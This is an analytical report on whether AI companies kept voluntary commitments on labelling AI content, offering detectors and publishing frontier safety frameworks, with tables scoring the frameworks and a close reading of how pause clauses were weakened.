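| The Washington Post, 2025 | One video on eight platforms | One platform disclosed that it was not real |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third; Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images (14%) |

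The Washington Post's clip is the clearest example of a label that did not inform viewers. Before posting it, the newspaper confirmed that the video's Content Credentials included the words "Created using Generative AI". All eight platforms removed the credentials. Only YouTube gave users any notice, and they had to open the video's description to see it. The notice read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

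One video can't show how often labelling fails, but Indicator found the same problem in larger tests. In the first, Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only content made with its own. By March 2026, every platform except Instagram had improved. The two tests used different sets of files, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Part of the problem is that companies write their labels in formats that other companies do not read. *AI disclosure on social media*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, attributes the March results to this mismatch. Meta marked its images with a simple tag, which Instagram and Pinterest read but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Google and OpenAI used different versions of C2PA, and Pinterest could read only OpenAI's. IPTC recommends that every AI generator write both the simple tag and the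 C2PA record.

Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helped develop C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms use a file's C2PA data internally without displaying it. Users may therefore not know they are looking at AI content, even when a company marks every file correctly and its platform detects every mark.

The commitment covers content from a company's own systems, so OpenAI did not break it when TikTok ignored a label. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled all the OpenAI content in the March test, which shows that OpenAI's marks work where platforms read them. OpenAI has less of an excuse for the version of Sora it offered to software developers in 2025, which added neither a visible watermark nor Content Credentials, according to The Washington Post.

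Google and Meta can less easily blame others because they own both AI generators and large platforms. When YouTube or Instagram fails to label an image from its owner's tool, the company has complied only nominally, because it has marked the content without making sure that users can tell it is AI-generated. However, Instagram's 14% does not directly measure how well Meta kept its promise, since the test also included Google's and OpenAI's images.

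### Detectors for the public

The companies also promised to develop tools that show whether content came from their own systems. Such a tool can help when a platform has hidden or removed a label, but only if the public can use it. In 2025 OpenAI kept its detector for Sora videos internal. It released a public checker in 2026, but by that summer the checker worked only for images and audio. Google began adding SynthID checks to its Gemini chatbot in late 2025, and Meta opened its own detector to the public in summer 2026.

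Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined thirteen companies that August, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe and Mistral. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Among the others, only one detector recognised every test image from its own company's generator. A Reuters test in July had found that Meta's tool missed some of the company's images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could remove the signal.

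Laws in California and the European Union began requiring public detectors on 2 August 2026, so tools that appeared that summer are weak evidence that companies were acting on their 2023 promise. Google's earlier release is somewhat better evidence.

Google's, OpenAI's and Meta's detectors each check only for their own company's content, so someone with a suspicious picture has to try them one by one. Even if all three detectors are reliable, negative results from all of them don't show that the picture is real.

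## Who published a safety framework by February 2025

The Seoul signatories promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. This is the easiest of the White House and Seoul commitments to check, because it specifies a document and a deadline. Ten of the sixteen original signatories published a framework. Of the four companies that joined three days before the deadline, two have one.

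These figures come from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of published frameworks, as it stood in December 2025. Other counts look worse. One watchdog found that ten of the original sixteen companies had fallen short, but the difference is mostly due to its stricter reading of the same evidence.

### Checking a framework

Whether a company met the deadline depends on when it first published its framework, which is often not the date on the current version. METR lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, the first from September 2023 and the latest numbered 3.4. Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, but by mid-2026 it was using the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Someone who checked only the newer document could wrongly conclude that Meta had missed the deadline by a year.

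The assessor then has to decide whether the document covers severe risks from frontier models. Samsung has published a safety framework for on-device AI, meaning models that run on a phone or other device. These are not the highly capable general-purpose models that the Seoul text covers. IBM has summarised its existing AI governance practices but has not set out how it would manage severe risks. METR counts neither document as a framework, which seems right.

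Finally, the assessor compares the document with the Seoul commitments one by one, from risk assessment (I) to the role of outsiders (VIII). Because commitment VIII includes the words "if at all", a company can satisfy it by saying that no outsiders are involved, but not by leaving the subject out.

METR has done part of this comparison. It looked in each framework for nine elements: capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards on deployment, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, efforts to bring out a model's full abilities in tests, a timetable for tests, accountability, and a process for updates. The list overlaps with the Seoul text, but METR did not check whether a company explained its choice of thresholds or consulted its government, as commitment II requires. The only thresholds it looked for were based on capabilities, whereas the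 Seoul text allows others, such as estimates of risk. According to METR, Naver's framework has no capability thresholds, but that alone does not prove that Naver ignored commitment II.

### The twenty signatories

The last column shows how many of the nine elements METR found in each framework in December 2025. Companies marked with an asterisk signed in February 2025.

| Signatory | Document | First published | Latest known status | Elements |
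|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Version 3.4, which followed version 3.3 of May 2026 | 9 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | Published; implementation in progress, mid-2026 | 9 |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | Version 3.1, mid-2026 | 9 |
| Magic* | AGI Readiness Policy | July 2024 | No update listed, December 2025 | 7 |
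| Naver | AI Safety Framework | 2024 | No update listed, December 2025 | 5 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2, mid-2026 | 9 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | February 2025 | No update listed, December 2025 | 9 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 | No update listed, December 2025 | 4 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 | No update listed, December 2025 | 9 |
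| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | No update listed, December 2025 | 8 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | February 2025, as a draft | Revised August 2025 | 6 |
| Nvidia* | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025 | No update listed, December 2025 | 5 |
| IBM | Summary of governance practices only | – | No framework, December 2025 | – |
| Samsung | On-device AI framework only | – | No frontier framework, December 2025 | – |
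| Mistral | None | – | None, June 2026 | – |
| Zhipu | None | – | None, June 2026 | – |
| Inflection | None | – | None, December 2025 | – |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None | – | None, December 2025 | – |
| 01.AI* | None | – | None, December 2025 | – |
| MiniMax* | None | – | None, December 2025 | – |

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) gives the dates for the first four frameworks and found no others in September 2024. It seems to have missed Naver's, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) dates to 2024.

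By December 2025, METR's index listed updates to only four of the twelve frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Meta has since revised its framework. The other seven companies may have too, so anyone using the table should look for newer versions before scoring them.

Mistral, the only French signatory, did not publish a framework by the deadline, the February 2025 summit in Paris. The Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence until 3 June 2026, still had found none. Mistral has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories agree to define measurable tiers of severe risk. It may therefore have done some of the same work for regulators, but that would not meet the Seoul commitment to publish a framework.

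Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has given conflicting answers about whether it has a safety framework. In the July 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it described its framework as "Published & Implementation in progress". In the 2026 survey, it said it had no official framework yet. METR found no framework from Zhipu between the two surveys, so the first answer was probably wrong.

Similarly, Google told the institute in a 2026 survey that it had fully implemented its framework, but the institute's grading sheet describes implementation as still in progress. Survey answers can help locate company documents, but they can't replace those documents as evidence.

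*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by November 2025. 01.AI and MiniMax signed only three days before the summit, so it would be harsh to fault them for missing the deadline, but by December 2025 they had had ten months to publish one.

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) reports that seventeen Chinese developers agreed to separate voluntary commitments at home, which include defining "realistic safety risk baselines". Such a baseline could serve much the same purpose as a Seoul threshold, but an assessor should not accept a promise to define one in place of a published framework.

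Zhipu acted on a severe risk without having a framework. In August 2026, it delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The Seoul commitments were meant to produce decisions like this. But Zhipu has published no threshold, so outsiders can't tell what level of risk led to the delay, or whether the same level would delay its next model.

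### Why the counts differ

The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, published its Seoul Commitment Tracker soon after the deadline. The group checked whether each of the sixteen original signatories had met every component of the commitment, not just whether it had published something. The Midas Project (2025) announced on 19 February that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not met every component.

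The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, gives a fuller breakdown of the same tracker in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*. It reports that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. This fits METR's index if the four partly compliant companies had published incomplete frameworks. Those four and the six fully compliant companies would then be the ten original signatories with a framework, and the six without one would be IBM, Samsung, Mistral, Zhipu, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute.

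So "ten of sixteen" is correct both for the companies that published a framework and for those that failed to do everything they had promised. Four companies, probably including Meta and xAI, are in both groups. If all twenty signatories are counted, as in the Chinese preparedness paper, the number without a framework is eight rather than six, because 01.AI and MiniMax are included.

The tracker also gave each company a letter grade. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. Even companies that had met every component scored no higher than a B-, so the grades must reflect a framework's quality as well as its completeness. The Midas Project's main complaint was that risk thresholds were vague and left out important risks, even at OpenAI and Microsoft. It credited companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that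 act autonomously or deceive their developers.

These grades are one organisation's judgement from February 2025. Anthropic's B- applies to version 2.0 of its policy, which the company has since replaced seven times. The grades are still a useful record of what companies had delivered by the deadline, but they are a poor guide to the frameworks now in force.

METR found all nine of its elements in Meta's framework, while the Midas Project counted Meta among the companies that had missed part of the commitment. A later revision is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since METR's index recorded no update to Meta's framework in 2025. More likely, the two groups applied different standards. METR recorded whether a framework dealt with a subject, and it warns that listing a framework is not an endorsement of its contents.

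METR found all nine elements in six frameworks, and the Midas Project found that six companies had met every component. The two groups of six are different, since only METR's includes Meta.

### Cohere's framework, component by component

Cohere, a Canadian company that builds AI for businesses, is a good test case because it published its framework on time but included the fewest of METR's elements. The findings below come from comparing METR's description of the framework with the Seoul text, and are not the Midas Project's scores.

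| What the Seoul text asks for | What Cohere's framework contains | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Publication by the Paris summit | Public when the summit opened | Met |
| A focus on severe risks | Malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination, insecure code | Partly met |
| I. Risk assessment before deployment | No timetable for evaluations | Not shown |
| II. Thresholds for intolerable risk | No capability thresholds | Not shown |
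| III. Safeguards, including security for weights | Both kinds of safeguard | Met |
| IV. A process for stopping | No conditions for halting development or deployment | Not shown |
| VI. Accountability | Some accountability arrangements | Met in outline |

Cohere complied only nominally, mainly because of the gaps on thresholds and stopping. It could in principle have used a threshold that does not depend on a model's capabilities, but it gave no conditions for halting, so readers can't tell what would make the company hold back a model.

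Cohere chose this focus deliberately. Sara Hooker, then its vice president of research, said at the Paris summit that the company's response centred on "privacy and security", data, and the effects of AI in different languages. She contrasted this with other companies' interest in "more sci fi, long-term risks", according to *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears* (Hersey, 2025).

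This has some merit, since Cohere's customers are probably more likely to suffer a data leak than a biological attack, and a company whose models trail the leaders could argue that it has no frontier models. But Cohere had signed a commitment about severe risks, and it called the result a "Frontier Model Framework". If it believed its models were not capable enough to need thresholds, it could have explained why and said what level of capability would require them.

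METR notes that neither Cohere's nor Nvidia's framework concentrates solely on catastrophic risk, though Nvidia's does cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nvidia's framework also includes conditions for halting development, which Cohere's lacks.

### How much the pledge caused

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published frameworks before they signed in Seoul, so the pledge cannot have caused them to publish. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) describes the Seoul commitments as drawing inspiration from these three frameworks. Magic also published its framework seven months before it signed.

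The pledge probably did influence the other seven original signatories that published. Naver published its framework in 2024, and Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in February 2025. Without the deadline, it is hard to explain why six companies in three countries would publish in the same month. Meta announced its framework as "in line with the commitment we made" in Seoul, according to a passage quoted by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors company policies.

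METR counted twelve safety frameworks in March 2025 and still counted twelve in December. The companies without a framework seem to have felt little pressure to produce one after the summit.

The main rival explanation is that companies published frameworks because of new laws. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework, and the European code calls for similar thresholds, so some of the seven companies might have published by 2026 anyway. But the coming rules don't explain why so many published in one month of 2025. They may better explain the later revisions, which the Future of Life Institute links to approaching compliance deadlines in the United States and Europe.

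The deadline seems to have prompted companies to publish documents more than to finish their policies. xAI published a draft in time but then missed its own May deadline for a final version (Çelebi, 2025, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*). Cohere's framework left out the hardest parts. By contrast, G42's contains all nine of METR's elements, although the company was not among the early adopters. SaferAI, a risk management organisation, co-wrote G42's framework, according to Campos (2025) in *The EU Code of Practice*.

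G42's example shows that a developer without the expertise to write a framework can bring in people who have it. This weakens one possible excuse for the companies that published no framework. METR has also published sample drafts, including one for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier.

### What companies and governments said about the missing frameworks

The companies that missed the deadline have given little explanation. Mistral told the news agency AFP in 2026 that the Future of Life Institute's index did not suit its approach to developing models, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. But Mistral could reject the index and still publish its own safety framework.

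Zhipu came slightly closer to giving a reason. In the 2026 survey, it said it had an internal plan for keeping artificial general intelligence safe and under control, but had not published it because the field was developing rapidly and many uncertainties remained. The survey question was not about the safety frameworks promised in Seoul, and Zhipu's answer would be a poor excuse for not having one, since signatories may revise their frameworks as the science develops.

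A company could also argue that it doesn't build frontier models. That might be plausible for Samsung if it makes only small models for its own devices, but it is less convincing for Zhipu. When GLM-5.3 came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to its launch page in a warning about openly available models with cyber skills "at or near the state-of-the-art". Brockman has an interest in the subject as a competitor, but Zhipu's decision to delay releasing the weights suggests that it took the danger seriously too.

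The governments that had secured the promises did little in public to follow them up. France, which hosted the Paris summit, left the companies' frameworks out of the official programme, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* from RUSI, a British defence and security research institute. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes organisations presenting the frameworks in hotels around the city instead. The summit was the obvious time to check which companies had published a framework, but it produced no official list.

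The UK government's page for the commitments shows no change since 7 February 2025, when the government added the four new names. The technology ministry did not respond when MLex asked for comment that day.

Members of Parliament pressed the British government that summer, and one asked what it was doing to make sure all signatories honoured their commitments. Feryal Clark, a technology minister, replied on 7 July that the government expected them "to stand by their agreements" and that the AI Security Institute was discussing frameworks with all major developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Clark did not mention that several signatories still had no framework five months after the deadline.

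Clark was no more specific when asked about a particular company. Asked for an assessment of Google's compliance in relation to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, the minister gave none, but repeated the same expectation and welcomed Google's recent framework, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). The government may well have been more demanding in private, but ministers did not publicly criticize companies that had made them the promise and published nothing.

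South Korea's position is harder to judge. Its minister, Lee, welcomed the commitments and set out expectations of the companies in the UK government's announcement in May 2024, but that was nine months before the deadline. One of the country's two signatories, Naver, was the first company to publish a framework after signing in Seoul. The other, Samsung, still had only its on-device document at the end of 2025.

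In a 2026 letter, the UK House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government whether it still considered the companies' voluntary commitments sufficient or was considering new legal requirements.

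## What the published frameworks bind companies to do

Twelve Seoul signatories have published a safety framework, but a framework can commit a company to very little. In commitment IV, the signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below their own thresholds. Whether a framework contains that promise usually depends on a few clauses, and sometimes on a single verb. If a company writes that it "may" pause under stated conditions, rather than that it "will", it has not committed to pausing, because it was already free to do so.

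### How to read a clause

An assessor should look for five things:

1. The threshold, meaning the ability or level of risk that brings the clause into force.
2. The measurement that shows whether a model has reached it.
3. The safeguard that the company must then have in place.
4. The person or body that decides whether the safeguard is good enough.
5. The exceptions that let the company carry on anyway.

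One of the strongest clauses is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which applied from May 2025 until February 2026. Its weapons threshold was a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic ran a full set of tests whenever a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. This meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power combined with better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements. Testers had to use versions of the model without safety training. Unless Anthropic could show that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold, it had to act as though the model had reached it.

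The required safeguards were called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Red-teaming had to show that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help from the model. Security had to protect the model's weights from most thieves, but not from states that specifically targeted the company. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board.

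If Anthropic could not put ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those were also inadequate, it had to withdraw the model, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It also had to pause training of any equally capable model until the ASL-3 security standard was in place.

A footnote added a wider exception based on rivals' conduct, discussed below. The clause also left much to judgement because Anthropic set no pass mark for its tests.

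xAI's framework of August 2025 is much weaker on the same points, going by the passages that Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI quote in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It starts well. xAI put its threshold for misuse in numbers, at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. It also described five steps in making a biological or chemical weapon at which a model might help, in more detail than any other company.

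xAI's February draft included specific capability thresholds, but the August version dropped them, so readers can't tell how capable a model must be before xAI would expect harm on that scale. On security, xAI stated only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". SaferAI gave xAI 0% for reporting risks to senior management and 10% for describing its governance, so who makes decisions is also unclear.

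Under its framework, xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if a risk is "material and unjustifiable". Because of the word "may", the clause never requires a shutdown and so needs no exceptions. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute similarly called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no procedure linked them to decisions about releasing models.

### What SaferAI found in twelve frameworks

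SaferAI published its study in December 2025 and revised it in March 2026. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, and supported every score with a quotation and a reason. They gave firm commitments more credit than discretionary ones. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks |
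|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
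| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

The median score is 18%. A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from its peers would score 54%. (The study's results table lists 51%, apparently because it uses the best single company's score for risk analysis instead of combining the best provisions.) For many of the gaps, then, another company has already published something better, so the state of the science doesn't explain them.

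Some of the best provisions come from companies behind the frontier. Naver gives its board or a risk committee the final say on risk decisions, and promises to evaluate its models every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. SaferAI suggests that leading developers could learn from such companies, but also that ambitious promises are easier to make when there is less pressure to keep them.

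A **risk tolerance** is the most risk a company will accept. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining one that outsiders could check. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not say what probability of such harm it would accept. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened risk" or "severe harm", so the phrase could cover both a one-in-ten and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster.

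**Unknown risks.** Nine companies scored 0% for promising to look for kinds of risk they had not already listed, and the other three scored at most 10%. By contrast, OpenAI's first framework included a dedicated workstream for finding new categories of risk and described its list of risks as almost certainly incomplete.

Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" in their frameworks for important steps, including pausing development. Executives usually have final authority. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can accept the remaining risk and can make decisions without the group.

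Companies have a reasonable argument for flexible wording, because nobody yet knows which safeguards will work best on future models. They may also want to limit their legal exposure, since California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and a vague promise is harder to violate. SaferAI concludes that the current frameworks work better for a company's own learning than for holding it to account. Seoul signatories have less freedom to be vague, however, because they promised accountability and thresholds that someone could check.

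### Which low scores count against a company

SaferAI took its criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and describes them as aspirational, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a company broke its Seoul commitments. The table separates findings that bear on those commitments from findings that reflect a higher standard.

| Seoul commitment | SaferAI's finding | Does it bear on compliance? |
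|---|---|---|
| II. Explain how the company chose its thresholds | No company documented how it set its risk tolerance | Yes |
| II. Make it possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold | Eight companies scored 10% or less for numerical thresholds | Only if the wording is too vague to test; the text does not require numbers |
| III. Explain how safeguards will keep risk within the thresholds | xAI and Naver scored 0% for security measures | Yes |
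| IV. Stop if safeguards are not enough | Eight companies scored 25% or less | Yes |
| VI. Assign roles and resources | The median score for a dedicated risk officer was 0% | No; the text does not require this post |
| VII. Report to the public | Google DeepMind scored 25% for promising to disclose its risk assessments | Partly; a company can publish results it did not promise in its framework |
| VIII. Explain the role of outsiders, if any | Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored 10% for outside audits | No; a company only has to explain what it does |
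| None | No company scored above 10% for seeking unknown risks | No |
| None | No company combined probability and severity in its risk tolerance | No |

The finding on commitment IV matters most because it means two-thirds of the companies with a framework had no clear and binding promise to halt development, although they had all signed one in Seoul. SaferAI gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI 50% each on this criterion. xAI's score seems generous, since its "may" clause binds it to much less than Anthropic's duty to pause training does.

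An overall score of 18% therefore doesn't mean 18% compliance. Stelling and colleagues also scored only the text of the frameworks, not the quality of the processes or whether companies followed them. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind because its wording was more explicit, whereas AI Lab Watch, which also looked at conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

SaferAI also has a disclosed conflict of interest because it co-wrote G42's framework, which came third. Nothing suggests that it deliberately favoured G42, but an organisation is likely to write a framework that suits its own idea of a good one. G42's rank depends heavily on the governance criteria. Without them, G42 drops to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind, and OpenAI overtakes Anthropic.

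The scores are also out of date for some companies, most of all Anthropic. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

### How Anthropic's duty to stop changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February. Anthropic has revised it four times since. The table applies the five questions to the weapons clause in version 2.2 and in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

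| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons for people with basic training | Much the same for chemical and biological weapons; radiological and nuclear weapons no longer listed |
| Measurement | Anthropic assumes a model has crossed the threshold unless it can show otherwise | No fixed tests; Anthropic sets out its evidence and reasoning in a risk report every three to six months |
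| Safeguard | ASL-3 | ASL-3 protections or better |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same, plus the board and trust if comparison with rivals plays a major role |
| If safeguards fall short | Withdraw the model or delete its weights; pause training of equally capable models | No stated duty to stop at this threshold |

The last row shows the biggest change. In the new policy, Anthropic separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The requirement for a strong argument that a model is safe enough is now one of the industry recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting alone.

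Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can show they have contained catastrophic risk. In the second case, it must match them before continuing. It has no duty to delay when a competitor with weak safeguards is level or ahead, which is the situation Anthropic was most worried about.

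Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic defines these by their ability to automate AI research, not by how much they could help someone make a weapon. A model could therefore cross the weapons threshold without either promise applying to it.

This makes the definition of automated research very important, and Anthropic has changed it several times. In version 2.2, one threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that this possibility was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped the threshold.

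The timing looks bad, but there are other explanations. Version 3.0 includes a separate threshold for models in a position to sabotage important work, which covers much of the same danger. The employee who led the rewrite had also been pushing for it for about a year, according to the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

A model now counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has roughly doubled and automation is probably part of the reason. In version 3.4, Anthropic added that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI tools. METR's November estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before suggests that whether the duty to delay applies could soon depend on these details.

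The new policy is stronger in other respects. The risk reports must cover models in use and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. If the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by citing competitors' weak safeguards, it must publish its reasoning about those competitors and what it did to encourage regulation. Since April, the trust has been able to request an outside review of a report. These provisions give the public more information about a decision to go ahead, but they don't prevent Anthropic from making that decision.

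Anthropic also clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. By version 3.4, it said that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer, but neither statement requires it to pause.

### Had Anthropic promised to stop unconditionally?

People who followed the policy closely disagree about how much of a promise Anthropic gave up. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the employee who led the rewrite, argues that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had specifically warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. The post also accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had promised to pause even if other developers did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression.

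One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the discussion site LessWrong replied that Anthropic had presented the old policy as unconditional, and could have written that its commitment depended on other companies if it had meant that. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, also describe the old policy as a commitment to pause. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

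Version 2.2 partly supports each side. Its introduction describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and mentions no condition about rivals. The footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had acquired dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. But that was an exception to a general duty, whereas the new policy requires Anthropic to stop only if a special situation arises.

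### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta

Google DeepMind's changes were less sweeping. According to SaferAI, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, unlike version 2.0, allowed the company to justify deploying a model by comparing the risk it would add with the risk competitors already created.

Google DeepMind also made several thresholds harder to check. Its threshold for AI research had referred to a substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", compared with progress in 2020–2024. Version 3.0 instead uses "historical rates" as the baseline. The company had said it "will" update its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough, but now says it "may" update them. It also replaced the names of the three internal councils responsible for reviews with an "appropriate governance function", which makes it harder to know who could halt a model.

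OpenAI committed to "halt further development" when a model reached a critical threshold, according to SaferAI, but did not say whether it would withdraw a model already in use. Its framework also let it judge its safeguards against competitors'. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group, since a duty to halt is weaker if leaders under commercial pressure can reject the group's advice.

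In its 2025 framework, Meta clearly promised to stop development if safeguards failed, but only for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A Meta model would not meet that threshold, however dangerous it was, if a rival's model already made the same attack possible. An assessor should compare this clause with the one in Meta's 2026 framework before deciding how far the company has retreated.

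The Seoul signatories also promised to explain such changes. Anthropic weakened its commitments the most, but it kept this promise better than Google DeepMind or xAI. It published a long justification for version 3.0 and has kept a public log of its changes, while SaferAI found no clear justification for the weaker wording at the other two companies.

### The Future of Life Institute's finding

The Future of Life Institute reported in its July 2026 index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Its reviewers called this moving the goalposts and argued that it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The institute added in its two-page summary that companies were retreating even as they publicly called for a pause.

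The index covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gathered public documents and survey answers up to 3 June, so it judged Anthropic on version 3.3 of its policy, not 3.4. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in each area and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute published average grades but kept individual ones confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

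The panel is not neutral about AI's dangers. According to Axios, the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and reviewers such as Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj share its serious concerns. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Anthropic ranked first with a C+, but a panel with more people from industry might have given higher grades.

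The finding on pauses depends less on the reviewers' views, because anyone can compare two versions of a policy. It is plainly right about Anthropic, which says it no longer makes the commitment unilaterally, and it fits SaferAI's account of Google DeepMind. The finding is harder to check for OpenAI and Meta from the index, because its web page does not quote the clauses that changed.

Russell went further, saying that companies were now planning to release models "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". This overstates Anthropic's policy, which allows a dangerous release, a serious weakness, but does not amount to a plan for one. The company may continue when risks across the industry are high, but it must explain why the benefits justify those risks.

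### Why companies say they changed their minds

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one developer pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on leading models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

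Anthropic warned again in June 2026 that slowing down alone could backfire, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026). Google DeepMind's chief executive had expressed similar concerns, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The Frontier Model Forum, to which all four companies belong, has argued that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a company if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

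This is a serious argument, but it doesn't fully explain the rewrite. Anthropic conceded in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and the footnote in version 2.2 would already have let the company respond if it did. Worry about reckless competitors is a good reason to keep that exception, but a weaker reason to remove the general duty before anyone had needed the exception.

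SaferAI warns that clauses based on rivals' conduct could also lead companies to weaken their safeguards collectively. If one company lowers its safeguards, the others can cite that as a reason to lower theirs, and no company has to take responsibility for starting. Anthropic hopes its conditional promises will have the opposite effect, because competitors who invest in safety would oblige it to match them. That requires good evidence about what competitors do in private, which Anthropic admits it will often lack.

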